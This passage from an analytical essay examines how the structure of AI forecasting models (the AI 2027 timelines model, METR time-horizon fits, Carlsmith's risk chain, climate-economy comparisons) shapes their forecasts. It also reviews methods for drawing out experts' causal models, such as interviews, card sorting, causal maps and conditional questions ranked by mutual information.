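The A log A form is ahead of the power law for most of the first two years, but only the power law reaches infinity. Measuring how the growth rate responds to A would not help much either. Under A log A, the exponent measured at any moment is 1 + 1/log A. It falls from 2 at the start to about 1.13 when the index passes 1,000 times its starting value, but never reaches 1. Anyone who put a measured value into the power law would forecast a singularity that never comes. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the functional form, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude singular growth.

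The steps affect the dates even more. They delay the thousandfold mark by about two years, and three-month steps would bring it back to year 3. As with q in the toy model, an analyst could sample the step length, but only after someone had thought to include steps in the model.

Parameters still matter. If r is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the power law passes 1,000 after 3.7 years, and if r is 2, after one year. This range is far wider than the gap of about seven weeks between the power law and A log A. A forecaster who only wants the thousandfold date, and is confident that growth is continuous, should therefore worry about r first, but the form determines whether growth is singular.

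### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model, published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, depended heavily on a similar choice. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than people. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon until it reached the length thought necessary for such an AI. The forecasters gave a 40 to 45 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

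With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist who reviewed the code in 2025 made this a main point of a long critique. One reader had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation still put the most likely arrival in 2026, with a median of 2035. The original model sampled the first doubling time but kept the 10 per cent fixed. Lifland later improved the model by giving that figure a distribution too, but every positive value still makes the horizon infinite and changes only the date.

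The critic also showed that the data did little to determine the curve's shape. He fitted this curve and another faster-than-exponential one to METR's eleven data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then added more curves, each of which fitted if there was a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points, and got dates for the superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion.

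The "exponential" label was also misleading, because that branch allowed AI to speed up research and so it too grew faster than an exponential. A reader comparing the two branches could easily think the forecast covered a wider range of structures than it did. When the critic ran the model's research speed-up backwards in time, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. Running a model backwards can expose a bad equation, which sampling its inputs cannot do unless somebody compares the runs with the past.

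Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several corrections and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have been uncertain over several. But they found his alternative curve less plausible, and they defended acceleration by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecaster cannot leave out an important process just because nobody has measured it yet. They said that for someone very confident that the horizon has no built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 became significantly less likely, but still more than 10 per cent likely if the rest of the model stood.

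The argument for including acceleration is reasonable, but it does not establish that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI can do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark at any length with perfect reliability. It might still lack skills that the benchmark does not test.

### The cost of a missing term

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the old one, using Lifland's median parameters for both. The old model's forecast for the superhuman coder was January 2027 with the superexponential curve and September 2028 with the exponential one. The new model's forecast was December 2031, three to five years later. The group attributed the shift mainly to better modelling, especially of how AI helps research before it can do all the coding, and said that better modelling had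 changed its views more than new evidence had.

For the five-year difference the group gave a rough breakdown. The last column sorts the changes by kind, and the sorting is approximate.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | mostly structure, partly a bug |
| Experiments need computing power, not only labour | about 1 year | structure |
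| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | projected inputs |
| Other estimates, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year | parameters |

Part of the two-year item came from an assumption that the modellers did not know they were making. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in Jones's growth equation, but the old equations had no β, so nobody could sample other values for it. The group could have run the old simulation any number of times without discovering the omission.

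The new model gives only a 9 per cent chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. This shift shows how far the old simulation was from covering its makers' later views. A revised structure can also be wrong, and the size of the shift is not evidence that the new model is better.

### Leaving out time

Structural choices can also matter when a model has no growth equation. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of the risk from AI multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all occur for a catastrophe to happen. For example, people must build advanced AI, and it must seek power in ways they did not intend. An analyst can sample each probability, but the model has no dates, so it cannot represent a race between catastrophe and the work of preventing it.

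A modeller with a background in health economics added the race between catastrophe and a solution to alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend). In 2022 he surveyed people in the AI risk community about their probabilities and dates. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so on the medians alone the solution comes slightly too late. But the dates varied a great deal, and in about a fifth of the responses the solution came before the catastrophe. His simulation drew dates from the survey thousands of times and recorded whether the catastrophe, the solution or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic came first.

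The risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control fell from 9.8 per cent to 6.7 per cent. To isolate the effect of the structure, he held the probability of each step at its survey average. This did not isolate it completely, because the new structure needs dates as extra inputs, which the old chain could not use. The result also depends on his treating alignment as a single event that removes the risk entirely, and he warned that a more realistic account might handle it in stages. A good part of the lost probability went to other disasters, so the overall risk of disaster fell by less than 3.1 percentage points.

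In a companion essay, the same modeller had kept the chain of steps and run samples of the survey's probabilities through it, which gave a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. A commenter objected that any model in which many things must all go wrong is biased towards low answers. Nate Soares had made a related criticism of Carlsmith's chain, arguing that one could equally start with catastrophe as the default and ask how many things must go right to avoid it. The modeller replied that the companion essay had treated the structure as fixed, and agreed that some of its headline claims were too strong. He was not persuaded that a different structure would necessarily raise the risk of this particular catastrophe. Sampling could not settle this disagreement either, because it was about the chain rather than the numbers in it.

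### Changing the curve inside METR's data

Modellers can sometimes test a structural choice against data, and in one case they found that it mattered less than other things. The time horizons that feed so many timeline models are themselves the output of a small statistical model. METR gives an AI system about 230 tasks and assumes that its chance of success on a task that takes a human a time t is

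p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β (unrelated to the β of the growth equation) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gets an interval around h by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. As in input sampling, the type of curve never changes.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how the choice of model affects time horizon estimates. The standard curve allows almost no chance of failure on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by replacing all of the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled.

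METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular equation. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 per cent horizon and 2 for the 80 per cent horizon, and results for other AI systems generally varied less. Most of the results stayed inside the existing intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions because the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, for instance, the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to just over seven hours.

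So the data contributed more uncertainty than the equation in this case. But a different set of tasks could push the estimate up or down, while most of the reasonable changes to the model lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems. An interval wide enough to contain the alternatives can still be centred in the wrong place.

Correcting today's horizon has a modest effect on a forecast if the trend holds. At a doubling time of four months, changing the horizon by a factor of 1.5 moves METR's extrapolated date by a little over two months, and a factor of 2 moves it by four. The shift would be larger if the correction lowered the newest systems' horizons most, because the trend would then be less steep. By comparison, Kokotajlo's choice between exponential and superexponential growth moved his date for the automated coder by five years.

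METR could also check the rival curves by fitting each one without a group of similar tasks and then predicting the results on that group. The best predictions came from a version of the standard curve with the same steepness for all AI systems. More tasks also help. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a suite with a third more tasks, and twice as many that last eight hours or longer, lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Nobody can check predictions against the results of 2030 yet, so the shape of the future trend is much harder to test than the shape of the success curve.

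### When parameters matter more than structure

Climate economics offers the best-known evidence on the other side. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compares six prominent models that link the economy to the climate. The models differ greatly in their level of detail. DICE treats the world as a single economy and has 25 dynamic equations, while others divide the world into many regions and industries or include a full simulation of the atmosphere and oceans.

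The comparison focused on three uncertain inputs that every model could use: population growth, productivity growth and the eventual warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Running thousands of simulations on the largest models would have been impractical, so the teams ran each model on a grid of input values, and the researchers fitted a simple function that reproduced its outputs. They then drew the three inputs from common probability distributions and ran them through all six functions to get temperature, output, climate damage and other quantities up to 2100. Uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than the differences between the models, and productivity growth was usually the most influential of the three.

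This is a serious counterexample to the claim that structure always dominates, and there are good reasons for the result. Small differences in growth compound over time. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 2.4 times as large after 90 years as one that grows by 1 per cent. The study supplied this uncertainty to all six models as an input, so they shared the largest source of spread. It also looked only at paths with very limited climate policy. Models that disagree about how industry would respond to a steep carbon tax are likely to differ less when there is no such tax.

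Gillingham and colleagues say they address model uncertainty only to a limited extent, and they list scientific error, such as a mistaken theory inside a model, as a separate kind of uncertainty. Six models can agree closely because they share a mistake. The ranking also depends on which parameters an analyst allows to vary. An earlier US government study used three climate-economy models and harmonised only one uncertain input across them, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The resulting distributions differed substantially between models.

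Parameters are therefore likely to matter more than structure when the candidate models respond similarly to the same inputs, those inputs are very uncertain, and the question is not near a threshold where the models' predictions diverge. AI forecasts sometimes meet these conditions. New data on compute and algorithms shifted the forecast from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model by roughly a decade without any change to its equations. Structure is likely to matter more when one model has a feedback loop or limit that another lacks, or when the forecast extends far beyond the data.

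To find out which case applies, an analyst has to run several structures on the same inputs. Gillingham and colleagues could do this because different teams had already built the six models. A similar exercise with today's takeoff models would mostly compare variants of Jones's growth equation, so it would probably make structural uncertainty look smaller than it is.

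## Drawing out an expert's picture of cause and effect

An analyst who wants to compare several structures needs people to supply them, but surveys of AI researchers mostly collect dates and probabilities. The largest, described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. It produced the dates given earlier, 2047 for every human task and 2116 for all human labour. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so neither date is the median of the researchers' own answers.

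The gap of almost seventy years is strange because the definitions are so similar. The first milestone requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second requires the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

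Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about labour had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Some may have pictured physical work, or forecast when employers would adopt the machines rather than when automation would be feasible, as the question asked. Each explanation would call for a different model. For example, a forecast of adoption needs equations for how firms and laws respond, and a forecast that covers surgeons needs to include robots. The recorded dates do not show which of these people had in mind.

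The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The others gave its probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they could not tell which was more accurate.

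Grace and colleagues did ask one question about causes. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if one input had been halved: researcher effort, funding, progress in algorithms, work on training data, or the fall in computing costs. This is close to asking for an elasticity, but because only one input changes at a time, the answers cannot show whether extra researchers could make up for scarce chips, a point on which some of the takeoff models differ. So many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

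### Open interviews

The least restrictive way to get at an expert's model is to ask for an explanation and keep asking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) includes a full interview script. The expert imagines the same workforce as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with 30 fast-thinking AI copies in place of each employee. The interviewer then proceeds as follows:

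1. The expert picks a real project that took at least a month, says how long it would take in the imagined company, and explains what would stop it from going faster.
2. For each obstacle, the interviewer asks whether abundant AI labour could get around it, and then whether there are any others.
3. The expert estimates how long 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of AI progress would take.
4. The interviewer reads out other possible gains in efficiency, leaving out those the expert has already raised.

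The order matters because an interviewer who starts with the list supplies part of the structure. Each obstacle the expert names is a candidate variable, and each way around it is a candidate link. An answer of "it depends" is also useful because it can point to a cause that the analyst's model may lack. For example, an expert might be unable to give a rate of hardware progress without knowing whether AI will speed up the economy.

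Sometimes an interview yields a complete equation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who wondered when AI would reach a 40-hour task horizon and guessed "another five doublings". That is METR's trend model with a starting horizon of about an hour and a quarter. METR's later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over three doublings from that start. The interviewer can then ask whether each doubling will continue to take the same amount of time, and why.

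Causal Map, a software company, describes a more directed interview that starts from one or a few anchor topics. The interviewer asks for each topic's causes and effects, then for the causes of those causes and the effects of those effects. If the topic is better algorithms, the expert may name experiments as a cause, and then chips and engineers as causes of experiments. Afterwards the analyst standardises the names so that "GPUs" and "compute" do not become two factors by accident.

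Interviews take a lot of work. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each, and then transcribed and tagged the interviews. The typical problem with this method is that analysts mix their own categories into the expert's account. In this study a single author devised the tags, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants into the categories shown in most of the charts. The paper states in one place that all but one participant accepted that AI might improve itself autonomously, and in another that two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The two counts may rest on slightly different questions, but a modeller who needs to know whether an expert's model contains a feedback loop should draw the loop and ask the expert whether it belongs there.

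### Sorting concept cards

Experts may also use the same word for different things. Pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology, can reveal this before anyone draws a diagram. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which mapped disputes about the dangers of advanced AI, adapted it for AI safety experts.

The interviewer gives the expert a set of cards with terms about AI and asks the expert to sort them into groups that help explain what the terms mean. The expert talks while sorting, says what is unclear, and may add cards or copy one that belongs in several groups. The interviewer occasionally asks why two cards are together and whether other experts would agree. The output is the final arrangement and notes on the conversation.

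Suppose one expert sorts the card "recursive self-improvement" into a pile with "automated coding", and another puts it with "redesigning its own mind". An analyst who averaged their dates for recursive self-improvement would be combining answers to two different questions. Card sorting can reveal this difference with only a set of cards and a patient interviewer, and it imposes little on the experts beyond the choice of cards. But a pile shows only that an expert thinks its cards are related, not how. "Chips" and "investment" might share a pile because investment buys chips or because both could run short, so the analyst has to ask the expert for the reason.

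### Free-hand maps and pairwise questions

A causal map shows directions. Laukkanen (2012), in *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies*, dates the method to the late 1970s, when researchers began using it to record the causal beliefs of political decision-makers and organisations. In the free-hand version the analyst asks something like "What determines how fast AI improves?" and the expert draws boxes and arrows in any arrangement. One expert might draw

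chips → experiments → better algorithms → more capable AI → experiments

and explain that more capable AI designs and runs the experiments. This small drawing already contains the feedback loop that separates a takeoff model from a trend line.

Free-hand maps are quick to make, but they omit links. A missing arrow may mean that the expert sees no effect or that the expert forgot it, and the analyst can't tell which from the drawing. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* warns that delays can also hide a causal link and that experts often mix immediate causes with remote ones. For example, an expert could attribute a catastrophic forest fire to dead wood nearby or to decades of poor management. An AI expert could likewise draw an arrow to progress from chips or from the investors who pay for them. The right choice depends on the purpose of the model, which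 the analyst has to settle first.

In a variant called a semantic web, the analyst draws the diagram from an interview and labels each arrow with a verb. The verbs help because "chips limit experiments" and "chips speed up experiments" suggest different equations but would be the same arrow in an ordinary map.

Pairwise questioning imposes the most structure. The analyst fixes a list of factors, shows the expert two at a time and asks whether either affects the other. This catches forgotten links, but for n factors it takes n(n − 1)/2 questions.

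| Factors | Pairs | Time at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 45 | 23 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | 3 hours 38 minutes |

The half-minute is an assumption, and is probably too short for an expert who gives reasons. Asking about each direction separately, which a model with feedback loops may require, doubles the number of questions.

In *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown compared the two ways of making a map. Pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found the task harder, less engaging and less representative of their views. The last complaint is serious because the map is meant to record what the expert believes. A person asked whether chips affect revenue will probably say yes, even if chips affect it only through more capable AI, which the map already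 includes. The extra arrow then counts the same effect twice. A missing arrow is also a claim that evidence can contradict, and a map that connects everything to everything contains very few such claims.

A reasonable compromise is to let the expert draw the map freely and then ask about some of the missing arrows. If an expert draws ten factors and twelve arrows between different pairs, 33 pairs remain unconnected. The analyst might ask only about links that would close a loop or bypass a bottleneck, since these can change the shape of a forecast. Merging several people's maps is a separate task, and each map is easier to interpret before the analyst edits it to match the others.

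### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The project built a large network in Analytica, a modelling program. The network's boxes represent disputed hypotheses, and its final outputs are the probabilities of various ways advanced AI could go wrong. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part that covers takeoff and uses it to summarise the public positions of AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson, as well as the position of a generic sceptic.

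| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump in ability without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant slower doublings first | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Ability spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

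The table shows disagreements that a date would hide. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump around the time AI reaches human level. In the network, the jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs remain and on whether the last one supplies a "missing gear", a part the rest needs in order to work well. For example, a simulated brain that is 99 per cent complete presumably has far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities. Hanson expects no explosion, but he does expect an economy that doubles every few months, which would still be far outside human experience.

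Once AI reaches human level, the software route to an explosion has three conditions. Further improvements must not get harder too quickly, intelligence must not have a ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend more on earlier gains in intelligence than on outside constraints such as slow physical processes. The first condition corresponds roughly to β in Jones's growth equation. In a separate hardware route, AI researchers design better chips, which run more AI researchers.

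The network's arrows mean only that one belief should influence another, even though the network looks like a causal map. For example, one arrow runs from an early arrival date to a small number of remaining breakthroughs. Someone who learns that AI will arrive soon should infer that few breakthroughs remain, but working faster would not reduce the number needed. A modeller would have to reverse or remove such arrows before writing equations for how AI progress unfolds.

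The positions in the table are the project members' reading of public statements, and were not elicited from the people named. The members invited readers to point out views and uncertainties that the network failed to capture. Commenting on a finished diagram is much easier than drawing one, but people who comment will probably object to single boxes more often than they propose a different diagram.

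Pile sorting was meant to get around this by starting from the experts' own concepts. The team reasoned that experts can check an undisputed structure and attach probabilities to it, but that in AI safety they may not even agree on the terms. When the team described the method, it had run the sorting only internally, and its next steps depended on feedback and on finding collaborators. The usual ways of analysing card sorts suit simpler material, so the team had not worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. It does not appear to have published results from outside experts since. Its network is still useful as a list of questions to ask experts.

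### Interviews about automating AI research

Several recent studies have asked researchers how AI might automate AI research. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers and found that they largely shared a model structure. All expected engineering tasks such as coding and debugging to drive automation over the following five years. Two thought AI would fully automate much of this work by then, two expected only a modest effect, and the other four fell in between. Owen traces most of the disagreement to when AI would master engineering, so this group differed more over the value of a parameter than over which causes to include. One participant added that automating a given share of researchers' hours need not speed up research proportionally, which is a question of functional form.

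Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024, using the script above. Most named computing power for experiments as the main constraint. Three of them estimated how long a given amount of ordinary progress would take in the automated company over more than one span:

| | 3 years' progress | 10 years' progress | 30 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
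| Researcher 1 | 2 years | 4 to 5 years | 10 years |
| Researcher 4 | 0.3 years | 3 to 4 years | no estimate |
| Researcher 5 | 1 year | 1 to 2 years | no estimate |

Researchers 1 and 4 nearly agree on how much progress ten years would bring, but they disagree about when it would happen. Researcher 1 expects progress at 1.5 times the normal pace at first and two to four times later. Researcher 4 expects ten times the normal pace at first and then only about twice. A questionnaire that asked only about ten years would have recorded a consensus, missing that one researcher expects an acceleration and the other a sharp slowdown after an early burst. Researcher 4 attached very wide margins to these figures, so they are poor evidence about takeoff, but the difference in timing is a good reason to ask experts about several time spans.

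The researchers also disagreed about how far clever AI could stretch a fixed supply of chips. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. One objected that some methods work only at large scale, so even a thousand small experiments would miss them. Others raised possibilities that the model had left out. The company might use its AI workers to earn money for more chips, or train the next system on their output.

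Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. The participants were mainly divided between those who saw a fairly clear path to automated research and those who saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. This bottleneck differs from a shortage of ideas, so a model would need a separate variable for it. Participants also disagreed about whether there is a threshold. One thought progress would change character once AI could judge its own answers well enough not to need human time, while another saw a gradual process that had already begun.

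In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the same subject. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different mental models, and describe four:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research, and the resulting gains remove each bottleneck in turn.
- *Fizzle.* AI's share grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the process.
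- *Amdahl's law.* Some tasks resist automation and set the pace. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes ten times faster and no more.
- *Expanding pie.* Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very fast.

The four pictures amount to about three model structures. Explosion and fizzle could share a set of equations and differ only in the returns to research, for example with r above 1 for explosion and below 1 for fizzle. Amdahl's law requires a fixed set of tasks that AI cannot do, and the expanding pie requires a rule for how new tasks appear.

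Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute, because each side can explain away what it sees. One observer may take AI's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while another blames poor software tools. If AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can reply that those were the easy ones to specify and check. Writing the models down should make it somewhat harder to explain results away. For instance, the expanding pie model implies that human researchers will keep taking on new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and companies could record whether this happens.

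### Choosing the experts

A survey that estimates an average needs a sample that represents the field. Variety matters more when eliciting model structures, because one dissenter may supply a missing cause, while a twentieth expert who repeats a familiar account adds little. Field and colleagues therefore asked early participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. Forethought found its five experts through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

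Experts' views also vary with where they work. In the study by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. But participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for these companies, and sceptics noted that the companies need to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one participant said that those who raise such scenarios in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A panel drawn from only one group would probably miss structures that the other takes for granted.

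The right expert also depends on the part of the model. A machine-learning researcher can say what limits experiments, but an argument from the evolution of human intelligence needs an evolutionary biologist or a cognitive scientist. The leading researchers may give the most valuable accounts, but they have the least time, which is a practical reason not to ask them 435 questions.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks team also suggested that some people may be good at proposing models and others at forecasting with them. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI with no known special skill at forecasting, and the large effects of question wording on the answers support that caution. Someone who gives unreliable dates may still know exactly why experiments take so long. Forecasters can be chosen for their record of accurate predictions, but someone proposing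 a model needs only a coherent account that differs from the existing ones.

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute shows why the division cannot be complete. It compared eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting with ten superforecasters, who had excelled at predicting world events. The AI group's median probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029 was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Their written reasons showed that they also disagreed about what such a speed-up would cause. The AI group generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change the world's energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied artificial general intelligence, and they doubted that energy use would change so much because of physical barriers and human intervention.

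Forecasters therefore bring their own model structures, and an analyst who gives them someone else's model may get numbers from people who privately reject it. The analyst should show them the model's causal arrows along with the question and let them remove any they disagree with. Analysts should also treat forecasters' track records with some caution. Superforecasters earned that title on questions that have already been resolved, and success on those is weaker evidence of skill at choosing between growth equations for the 2030s.

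## Using conditional questions to find where experts' models differ

Drawing a causal map takes time, and some experts would rather give numbers. An analyst can learn part of an expert's model by asking how likely an outcome is, and then how likely it would be if some earlier event happened and if it did not. If the two conditional answers are far apart, the event matters in the expert's model. The forecasting platform Metaculus calls two such questions a conditional pair. In its example, forecasters estimate how likely Alphabet, Google's parent company, is to decline if the rival search engine Bing gains at least 5 per cent of the market, and how likely if it does not.

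### A worked example

Let U be the outcome that the world economy grows by more than 30 per cent in some year before 2045, and let O be the event that AI does nearly all AI research by 2032. Ana, an invented expert, first puts the probability of U at 10 per cent. The analyst then asks about O. Ana gives O a 40 per cent chance, and she gives U a 25 per cent chance if O happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Together these answers imply

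P(U) = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.13

So Ana has contradicted herself, and one of her four numbers has to change. Hickman and Agrawal describe the same move from 10 to 13 per cent in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, and take it as a sign that thinking about O has clarified the expert's view of U. But the 25 per cent may have been the careless answer, so the analyst should show Ana the conflict and let her choose which number to revise.

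Suppose she settles on 13 per cent, and two more experts answer the same questions.

| Expert | P(O) | P(U if O) | P(U if not O) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| Ben | 10% | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| Carla | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Ben doubts that AI will take over AI research by 2032, while Carla thinks it fairly likely but doubts that it would do much for the economy. A survey that asked only about U would record them as agreeing. Ben disagrees with Ana about the output of a timeline model, which is when AI will take over AI research. Better evidence on arrival dates would not settle Carla's disagreement with Ana, because it is about what happens afterwards.

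### Ranking cruxes by mutual information

A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's forecast of a larger question. Experts can name dozens, so the analyst needs some way to rank them that takes account of both the size of the change and the chance that it will happen. Mutual information does this. It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question:

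H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and zero when the answer is certain. The mutual information between U and O is the amount by which the expert expects her entropy about U to fall when she learns whether O happened:

I(U; O) = H(P(U)) − P(O) · H(P(U if O)) − P(not O) · H(P(U if not O))

For Ana this is 0.557 − 0.40 × 0.811 − 0.60 × 0.286, or about 0.06 bits, which is 11 per cent of her uncertainty about U. The next table compares O with two other cruxes she might name.

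| Crux | Chance of yes | P(U) if yes | P(U) if no | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research by 2032 | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.061 bits |
| Robots that build robots become almost free by 2032 | 1% | 90% | 12.2% | 0.022 bits |
| Spending on data centres doubles by 2029 | 50% | 15% | 11% | 0.003 bits |

Nearly free robots would change Ana's mind the most, but she thinks they are unlikely, so the question ranks second. Data-centre spending could easily go either way, but the result would barely change her forecast. A crux scores zero if the forecast would be the same whichever way it turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* page, which holds the data and code for a study discussed below, gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred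 people before 2030.

Scores for single cruxes cannot be added together. "AI does nearly all AI research" and "AI companies dismiss most of their researchers" might each score 0.06 bits, but once Ana knows the answer to one, she will learn little from the other.

The formula that Hickman and Agrawal use also differs slightly from the one above, because it keeps the expert's first answer for P(U) even if her later answers contradict it. They count a change of mind as information. With Ana's original 10 per cent, O scores 0.068 bits instead of 0.061. The extra 0.007 bits comes entirely from her revision, and a wholly irrelevant question would earn it too if thinking about that question had moved her from 10 to 13 per cent. (Their published code takes logarithms to base 10 although it labels the result as bits, so its scores are too small by a factor of 3.3. The ranking is unaffected.)

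### Forecasting on another expert's tree

An analyst can ask what each crux depends on, then repeat the question for each answer, building a tree that runs from U to increasingly specific events. Two experts can then compare trees. One may find a crux she had never considered, or see that both trees contain the same crux with very different numbers.

Comparing trees gets harder when experts build them from different concepts. Hickman and Agrawal call a person's basic concepts "primitives". In their example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, which covers every crisis, while Bernice judges separately how well governments would handle crisis A and crisis B. Two questions that are both essential to her are nearly the same to him. Something similar could happen if one AI expert thinks about "compute" and another about chips, electricity and investment. With a common list of questions,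 at least one of them would have to answer in someone else's terms.

Hickman and Agrawal therefore propose that each person also forecast on the other's tree. Suppose Arjun's answers imply 13 per cent for U on his own tree and 12 per cent on Bernice's, while hers imply 3 per cent on both. The choice of tree makes little difference, and they should argue about their probabilities. If Arjun instead gets 13 per cent on his own tree and 4 per cent on hers, the trees probably account for much of the disagreement. He may have put a cause in his tree that hers leaves out.

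Hickman and Agrawal have not tested this exchange of trees, but they tried out the scoring of cruxes at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the people in a room wrote cruxes for a hard question, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex couples in 2050. The other half judged the cruxes by forecasting on them, without knowing that a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3.5 had written some. On average, the model's cruxes scored higher. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the tournament was very small. It also measured only how informative people thought the cruxes were, and the 2050 question will not resolve for decades.

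### The conditional-trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate procedure to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The subject is risk, but the same steps would work for an arrival date:

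1. The expert gives a probability for extinction.
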